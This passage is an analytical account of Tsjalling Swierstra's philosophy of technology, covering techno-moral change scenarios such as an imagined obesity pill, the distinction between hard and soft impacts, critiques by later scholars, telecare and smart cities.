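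The project aimed to "plausibly predict" future controversies. The three were more modest in *Exploring techno-moral change*, their chapter in *Evaluating New Technologies* (2009), edited by Sollie and Düwell. There they called the future impossible to predict and presented scenarios as a way to stimulate the moral imagination. They therefore welcomed the fact that different people would write different scenarios about the same technology. The method has four steps:

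1. Describe the moral routines that people follow before the technology arrives.
2. Introduce the technology together with the promises its promoters are likely to make.
3. Use the recurring arguments of NEST-ethics to work out how critics would object and how promoters would reply.
4. Imagine how the conflict might end, with people adapting the technology, their morals, or both.

The last step is the most speculative, and the chapter offers two guides for it. The first is that general principles change more slowly than particular judgements. Respect for autonomy is very general and has survived in many settings. The rule that patients must give informed consent applies this principle to medicine and is somewhat less stable. Opinion can change quickly on a specific question, such as whether doctors should ask a ten-year-old for consent. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink compared this to the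 view from a train, where nearby objects rush past and the horizon hardly moves. An ending that respects the most stable principles is therefore more plausible than one that violates them.

The second guide is that people take a norm more seriously when they can follow it without great sacrifice. A technology therefore tends to strengthen the norms it makes easier to follow and weaken those it makes harder to follow.

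### The obesity pill

Their example was an imaginary drug that lets people eat as much as they want without gaining weight. They began with two existing Dutch views of obesity. The first is that obesity shows a weak will and that individuals have a duty to control their weight. The second, popular among policymakers and scientists, is that obesity results from people's surroundings, which the state should make healthier.

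In the scenario, promoters present the pill as a cure that will save society money and, as the price falls, close the gap in obesity between rich and poor. People who believe in willpower object that the pill turns a healthy body into something to buy instead of earn, and that a person who depends on a drug is not autonomous. Supporters of public health policy object that the people who most need the pill cannot afford it, and that it will draw attention away from unhealthy surroundings. The promoters reply that self-control was only the best method available until medicine offered a better one. They add that if rich people want to test the drug on themselves first, everyone else will benefit from the results.

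At first, doctors prescribe the pill only to severely obese patients for whom nothing else has worked. But the line between a disease and a bad habit is unclear, and patients have reason to want the diagnosis because it frees them from blame. They pressure their doctors, others buy the pill online, and it becomes a lifestyle drug. People come to see obesity as a disease and self-control as a quaint form of masochism. Support for changing the environment also declines, because individuals can now solve the problem themselves. The chapter calls this outcome "the liberation of fun" and stresses that it is only one possibility, which some people would continue to resist.

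The scenario shows how people could reach a very different morality while keeping all their general principles. Doctors act on the duty to help, patients ask for equal treatment, and consumers appeal to autonomy. Weight-loss drugs such as semaglutide now allow a rough comparison with reality. Debates about them have indeed involved willpower, cost and unhealthy food environments. But these drugs work largely by reducing appetite, so they do not offer the carefree eating that the scenario's ending depends on. The method seems to have anticipated the arguments better than the outcome, though a single case cannot establish this.

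In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (2010), Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding applied a similar framework to medical nanotechnology and the rules for experiments on humans. That year, the three also published a scenario study of tests for genetic susceptibility to disease. Swierstra and Keulartz (2011) returned to obesity, this time asking how genomics might change existing moral and political views of it.

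### The objection that scenarios are speculation

Nordmann had criticised this style of ethics in *If and Then* (2007), two years before he and Rip warned about "speculative ethics". He noticed that ethicists often begin with a conditional, such as "if it becomes possible to enhance the brain", and then discuss the consequences as though they were already on their way, losing sight of the doubt about the condition itself. Nordmann argued that people have limited time for ethical reflection and should not spend it on implausible futures while neglecting present problems.

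Swierstra replies that everyone involved with a new technology speculates, so policymakers are inconsistent when they accept developers' promises but dismiss ethical scenarios as fantasy. He also argues, citing a 2011 article he wrote with Federica Lucivero and Boenink, that people can test a scenario's plausibility by asking whether the technology is feasible, whether society wants it, and whether the behaviour in the story fits what is known about human psychology. In the abstract for his 2025 seminar at iHub, he added that ethicists can avoid empty speculation by basing their expectations on earlier interactions between technology and society.

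These checks exclude the wildest futures, but a scenario with several plausible steps can still be unlikely as a whole. Past cases help only if the new one resembles them, and a well-known case such as the pill may be a poor guide because people remember it for its unusually large effects. Recording what old scenarios got right and wrong would help.

Swierstra has a better answer in his account of why norms are hard to see. When he asks his students to write down the norms they follow in his class, they list rules about arriving on time and switching off their phones, which they notice because people often break them. Similarly, a new technology that disrupts a practice can reveal what people valued in it. Clemens Driessen and Michiel Korthals found that proposals for high-rise pig farms and laboratory-grown meat led people to express values hidden in existing ways of keeping pigs and eating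 meat. A scenario can therefore teach people about their present morals even if the technology never arrives. This answers Nordmann's concern about neglecting the present, as long as nobody treats the scenario as a forecast.

### Learning or merely adapting

Swierstra rejects two simple answers to the question of whether to judge new technology by present or future moral standards. Moral presentism always favours today's morality, and so ignores the possibility that future people will have learned something. Moral futurism always favours the morality of the imagined future, and so ignores the possibility that people today see some things more clearly.

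Swierstra takes the present seriously partly because, once a technology is in use, people acquire interests in it and rights to it, and alternatives disappear. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink compared the present to the "original position" of the American philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. People who do not yet depend on a technology can judge it with some of the same detachment.

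Swierstra also rejects foundationalism, because he thinks it discourages openness and willingness to learn. Following the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, he argues that people can question their prejudices without a fixed point outside history, by confronting a conflicting view, even an imaginary one. He compares living with technology to raising an adolescent or getting along with neighbours, where a single decision to allow or prohibit makes little sense and people have to keep renegotiating. He titled his 2011 inaugural lecture at Maastricht *Heracliteïsche ethiek* (Heraclitean Ethics).

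Swierstra calls the desired result "techno-moral learning", but learning implies improvement, and people can also adapt for the worse. In his history of organ transplants, surgeons needed organs from donors whose bodies had not completely shut down, and the new definition of brain death made it possible to take them. The definition solved the surgeons' problem, but that does not establish whether it was a better understanding of death or a convenient one for people who needed organs.

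A pragmatist could say that people have learned when they have heard everyone affected, considered the alternatives, and found a solution that does not create worse problems. But this is itself a standard, and so is Swierstra's suggestion that morals improve when people extend moral concern to more beings. He defends openness and willingness to learn as values that suit a dynamic technological culture. This defence is weak, because whether that culture deserves such support is part of the question. The chapter on the obesity pill contains a better one. If general principles change much more slowly than specific norms, people can use them to judge changes in those norms without claiming that the principles are eternal. This is enough for most of Swierstra's examples, such as people who stopped offering cigarettes because they applied an old rule against harming guests to new facts. But Swierstra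 has no clear test for telling learning from adaptation when the general principles are in dispute.

Techno-moral change is not a form of relativism. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) study changes in what people believe about right and wrong, and leave open whether the moral truth ever changes. Someone who believes in eternal moral principles can therefore accept nearly all of Swierstra's history as a history of beliefs. But such a history cannot be used to judge which beliefs are better. Vetter reports that Boenink and the philosopher Olya Kudina acknowledged in 2021 that techno-moral scenarios and similar methods are "normatively inconclusive".

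### Later accounts

Philip Nickel, Kudina and Ibo van de Poel argued that existing accounts of techno-moral change do not fully explain why new technologies are so disruptive. They proposed that moral uncertainty is the missing part, and examined the early pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and brain death. Swierstra had already written that people may be unsure for a time which standards to apply, but Nickel and his colleagues made this uncertainty, and the inquiry it prompts, central to the explanation.

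Danaher and Sætra instead reorganised the mechanisms. They distinguish six ways in which technology changes morals:

- It adds options.
- It changes the costs of making decisions.
- It makes new relationships possible.
- It changes the burdens and expectations within relationships.
- It changes the balance of power between people.
- It changes how people perceive a situation.

The first and last mechanisms are close to Swierstra's, and he and Waelbers had discussed power, for instance when patients use the internet to challenge their doctors. The new list gives more attention to relationships and to the effort that decisions require. It also shows how an added option can become a burden. Nobody had to explain being unreachable outside the house when telephones were attached to the wall, but people with a mobile phone may have to justify not answering. Danaher and Sætra do not claim that any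 one mechanism matters more than the others, so their classification, like Swierstra's, helps people look for moral change but not predict how much will occur.

Another revision concerns where moral change takes place. Swierstra emphasises public discussion and imagination. Kamphof (2015), in *A Modest Art*, studied homecare workers who had to use new equipment to monitor clients remotely. The equipment threatened the clients' privacy, so the workers experimented with practical ways of fitting it into their work. In doing so, they redefined what privacy meant there, with little open debate. Sharon (2015), in *Towards a Phenomenology of Technologically Mediated Moral Change*, agreed that earlier accounts had been "somewhat heroic", but saw Kamphof's as a smaller-scale supplement to them that paid more attention to relationships. If much moral change happens this way, scenario writers need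 to know a practice from the inside, and public debate may begin only after workers have settled many of the questions.

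## Effects that risk assessment leaves out

People who assess a new technology for a government usually ask whether it could explode, poison someone or pollute the environment. They seldom ask how it might change friendship, sexual morals or the way people see themselves. Swierstra calls the first kind of effect "hard impacts" and the second "soft impacts". Simone van der Burg wrote about soft impacts in 2009. In "Risk and Soft Impacts" (2012), a chapter in the *Handbook of Risk Theory*, Swierstra and Hedwig te Molder tried to explain why officials and engineers so often disregard them. Swierstra developed the explanation in the 2015 article in which he defined techno-moral change.

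### Three tests

According to Swierstra, the distinction arose from attempts to give technology assessment more authority. Nobody can know what a technology that hardly exists will do, so engineers and officials could easily dismiss an assessor's warnings as guesswork. Assessors gained a hearing by limiting themselves to effects that pass three tests:

- Can people quantify the effect? Assessors multiply the chance of a harmful event by the amount of harm, which turns a vague hazard into a risk that officials can act on.
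- Do people agree that it is harmful? This test follows the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Damage to health, to safety and, more recently, to the environment qualifies.
- Does the technology cause it directly? Harm from misuse does not normally count, though regulators can choose to deal with it.

An impact is hard if it passes all three tests and soft otherwise. Companies that are accountable for harm have a good reason to avoid it, and Swierstra thinks this has made technology safer, healthier and more sustainable. But soft impacts tend to become what he calls "orphan impacts", for which nobody is accountable.

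Worries about the Internet fail all three tests. Some people say that surfing the web makes them shallow, or that Facebook has turned friendship into a travesty. Such a loss is hard to measure. Others will reply that the new habits are merely different, and users help cause the result through what they choose to do online. The worry is also ancient, since Plato complained that the alphabet was destructive to true knowledge.

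Other effects pass some of the tests. Researchers may be able to calculate the chance that a genetically modified organism will spread in nature, while people still disagree about whether that would be a problem. People may agree that playing violent computer games all day is very harmful, but disagree about how far to blame the game or the player.

The results of the tests also change over time. Calling a technology "unnatural" used to be enough to show that it did harm, and few people noticed if it was unsustainable. Today engineers and policymakers take sustainability seriously and barely react when someone calls a food unnatural. An effect can become hard because people learn more about it. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed harmless until large-scale computing helped scientists establish the damage these chemicals do.

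Better measurement would do much less to settle a worry about friendship, because people disagree about what a good friendship is. An effect may therefore count as soft either because evidence is missing or because values conflict. More research can be expected to make it a hard effect only in the first case.

### Who draws the line

Swierstra reports this distinction without endorsing it. He calls it "largely rhetorical" and says that powerful parties (policymakers and technology developers) use it to decide which effects they will answer for. Others keep contesting it because they want their own concerns on the public agenda. He uses the two terms only as shorthand for this practice, so calling an impact soft does not mean it is small or unreal.

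He also gives three reasons why the line seems natural to many people, and they correspond closely to the three tests. Modern societies trust numbers more than words. Since the religious wars of the sixteenth century, liberals have tried to keep the peace by enforcing a few shared rules and leaving ideas about the good life to individuals. And most people think of technology as neutral tools. Before the Industrial Revolution, people worried mostly about effects we would now call soft, such as what printed Bibles would do to religion, or what guns would do to the code of honour in feudal Japan.

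Swierstra does not keep to this view throughout the article. He later describes soft impacts as a distinct type of effect, in which practices such as nursing or raising children change gradually, while hard impacts are typically isolated events. He also writes that moral ambiguity is essential to soft impacts, which would exclude his own example of violent games, since people agree on that harm. The three tests make a better definition because they cover all his examples and describe what officials and experts do, which researchers can observe.

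### How people talk about technology

Te Molder, who worked at Wageningen University, could make such observations because her field, discursive psychology, studies what people achieve by talking in a certain way, such as claiming authority or avoiding blame. Her chapter with Swierstra was part of a research project on food technology. According to the university's project page, *Expert-citizen interactions on food technology*, the public holds technologists accountable for soft impacts, but technologists typically feel unable or unwilling to take these into account in their research.

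In the first of the chapter's two cases, people with coeliac disease, who cannot tolerate gluten, had an online discussion about a future pill that promised to replace their lifelong diet. By "rejecting" the pill, they showed concern about what it would do to their identity and to the values contained in the way they had learned to handle the disease. A survey about side effects would probably not have revealed these concerns.

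In the second case, experts discussing consumers' wish for "natural" food treated it as a private and invalid preference that needed no further debate. Swierstra had encountered the same kind of dismissal in debates about nanotechnology, but here the researchers could examine how experts made it in actual conversation.

Petra Sneijder, a postdoctoral researcher on the project, analysed group interviews and online discussions among consumers. She found that when they talked about new foods they, too, claimed some matters as their own territory, and so presented themselves as autonomous and critical. This may partly work against them, because although a person who claims authority over a private matter is hard to contradict, an expert can agree that the matter is private and then leave it out of the discussion.

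The researchers also held three workshops in which food engineers, consumers and policymakers examined how they separated hard from soft effects and public from private concerns. Closely studying conversation is a good way to learn how people dismiss a concern, but it cannot show how often they do so. Patients who object to an imaginary pill might also still take a real one.

### The argument for public debate

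Swierstra concludes that society can no longer leave soft impacts to private choice. His argument has four premises, and he largely takes the last one for granted:

1. Institutions accept responsibility only for hard impacts.
2. Soft impacts are becoming more important.
3. Soft impacts are shared, and individuals can hardly avoid them.
4. Effects that people share and can hardly avoid deserve public attention.

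The first premise is generally true but has exceptions. European countries have data protection laws even though a loss of privacy is hard to quantify, and Dutch public bodies funded much of Swierstra's own research on soft impacts. Still, a government can fund a study of an effect much more easily than it can accept responsibility for the effect itself.

Swierstra offers two hypotheses in support of the second premise. One concerns affluence and draws on the "hierarchy of needs" of the American psychologist Abraham Maslow, in which people turn to friendship, recognition and self-development once they have food and safety. These higher needs are harder to measure, and people agree less about what would satisfy them. Swierstra notes that calories can be counted, but nobody knows how much aesthetic pleasure a healthy person should have each day.

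Psychologists have long questioned Maslow's ranking. And if, as in Swierstra's own historical account, people in much poorer, pre-industrial societies worried mostly about soft impacts, affluence cannot be necessary for such concern. At most, affluence explains why the concern returned after industrialisation had drawn attention to physical harm.

His other hypothesis is that technologies have become "intimate", a term he takes from a 2014 report by Rinie van Est and colleagues at the Rathenau Institute. In Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times*, technology belongs to the factory. Now it is also inside people, as with brain-stimulating electrodes, and between them, as with mobile phones. Some devices collect data about their users, and others, such as robots, resemble people. Swierstra argues that technologies this close to people help shape their desires, duties and ideas of a good life. He admits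 that radio, television and household appliances entered the home much earlier, so the change is one of degree. The hypothesis is still the more convincing of the two, because it does not depend on a disputed theory of needs.

His example for the third premise is the Internet. People began using it by choice, but it has changed work, study, care and relationships so thoroughly that staying offline is hardly realistic any more. The example is good but extreme. Someone who dislikes violent games can choose not to play them, even if other people's playing has some effect on the society they share. The premise therefore holds best for technologies that other people, employers or public services expect everyone to use.

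The fourth premise raises the most serious objection, that the state should not judge how people live. Swierstra himself cites Karl Popper's reason for concentrating on harm, which is that people who suffer can judge for themselves that they are suffering, and others can hardly deny that they would not want to change places with them. People do not agree in the same way about happiness. If a government acted on one view of friendship or family life, it would impose that view on everyone who disagreed.

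The history of sexual morals shows that this danger is real. Swierstra mentions that some cultures see homosexuality or female promiscuity as grave public harms, while others see them as private choices. A government that judged the contraceptive pill by the morals of the 1950s might have banned it, and most people in the Netherlands would now consider that a mistake.

Swierstra answers that private choice is not neutral either, because technologies help to define the good life for people who never discussed the matter. He also rejects the idea that an ethical debate has to end in permission or prohibition. This answers part of the objection, since people can discuss what a technology is doing to friendship without asking the state to enforce an answer, and the discussion can influence designers, buyers and research funders. But public money and public design standards also favour some ways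 of life over others. Swierstra's argument supports public debate much better than it supports regulation, because he wants to redraw the boundary between public and private matters but does not say where the new one should run or who may use public power to defend it.

According to WUR, a more practical reason for debate is that people accept new technologies largely because they trust technologists to take their wider concerns into account. If nobody will take responsibility for those concerns, the discussion fails before it starts. This reason would appeal even to a company with no interest in the good life. The risk is that a company could use the debate merely to win acceptance for a decision it has already made.

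### Telecare and everyday life

Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek (2015), in *Beyond checklists*, accept much of this work. They mainly criticize a different approach, in which ethicists check a technology against a fixed list of issues. They agree with Swierstra that such a list leaves out changes in the standards themselves. But they point out that there is no established method for anticipating the soft impacts of a particular technology, and they think work on soft impacts has concentrated on policymaking. They want to add the "micro-level" of everyday life, where people use a device, adapt it or refuse it.

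The main example is telecare, in which nurses and doctors monitor patients at a distance. Some physicians resisted it because they had to hand over part of their responsibility to a telecare centre and disliked how this affected their professional identity. They had no objection to what the equipment did. Other effects were welcome, such as nurses being less likely to judge patients by age or ethnicity when they could not see them.

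The technology's effects depended on how patients used it. Some heart patients had a mobile device for diagnosing heart rhythm disturbances, but they did not use it at work or on public transport because its beeps would have revealed their illness to everyone around them. Elderly people with poor hearing could not hear the beeps. A policymaker who looked only at the device's medical purpose could easily miss both problems.

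Kiran and colleagues therefore prefer "accompaniment" to assessment. In accompaniment, ethicists work with designers and users while a technology is being developed and used, and ask how it could play a good part in people's lives. Kiran and colleagues also argue that users have a moral duty to take an active part in deciding what sort of person, or patient, a technology helps them become.

Swierstra does not seem to have replied directly to Kiran and colleagues. On their first point they differ mostly in emphasis, because he also wants scenarios to draw on people who know a practice from the inside. The duty they place on users is more contentious. In 1997 Swierstra warned against holding individual engineers responsible for things beyond their influence, and the same can happen to patients. If an insurer pays for telecare but not for visits to a doctor, a patient can switch off a beeping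 device on the bus but cannot change the insurer's policy. Kiran and colleagues acknowledge that the duty becomes problematic when people cannot opt out. Their example strengthens Swierstra's case for treating such decisions as public ones.

### Digital technology

In a 2015 article, Swierstra mentioned several digital technologies as examples of intimacy. He wondered whether anyone could still be sure they knew more about themselves than big data could reveal. He noted that robots were starting to take over people's tasks and sometimes looked eerily human, and that programs called "e-coaches" were giving people automated personal advice on how to cope with their problems. He did not examine any of these technologies in detail.

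He said more about smart cities, which use sensors and computers to manage services such as traffic and waste. In October 2015, a six-member "smart council" began to examine the ambitions of the Dutch city of Eindhoven, according to *The State of Eindhoven* by the Nieuwe Instituut, a Dutch museum of architecture, design and digital culture. The museum named Swierstra as a member, along with Evelien Tonkens, who co-edited work on meritocracy with him.

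In *Being smart the smart way*, an essay for the same programme, Swierstra supported such projects but warned against assuming that every problem needs more digitisation. In a city with excellent bicycle paths, a bicycle courier may be smarter than a drone. He imagined streetlights that brighten as a cyclist approaches and sensors that alert neighbours when someone with early dementia strays from a safe route, then went through what could go wrong.

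Some of the problems also occur in other digital systems. Data that drivers give up in exchange for traffic guidance might reach officials who check their benefits, or a burglar who wants to know when they are stuck in traffic. A digital platform may also increase inequality, because residents who are least comfortable with technology will have less say in the neighbourhood's plans.

Other problems are soft impacts in Swierstra's sense. He thought that anonymity makes online abuse easier and that digital communication makes citizens impatient. Someone who can write an email in five minutes may not see why a reply should take weeks, but politicians need time to weigh interests and reach compromises. Neighbourhoods could end up making repeated requests that the city refuses. These suggestions are plausible, but he gave no data for them.

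Liability is a mixed case because, if the system fails and a woman with dementia gets lost, the harm is clear but the producer, the neighbourhood and the municipality may all share the blame. Swierstra was equally concerned about who would maintain such a system after its organisers had moved away or a company had changed its plans. He compared introducing one to getting married, since both require thought beforehand and years of upkeep. He also studied this problem in his smart cities research project.

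Swierstra returned to digital technology in *Knowledge repositories. In digital knowledge we trust* (2020), an editorial he wrote with Sophia Efstathiou for a medical ethics journal. They observed that changes in the methods and devices of biomedical research also deeply affect healthcare, although patients rarely see the research behind their treatment. He does not appear to have published a position on advanced AI or its risks.
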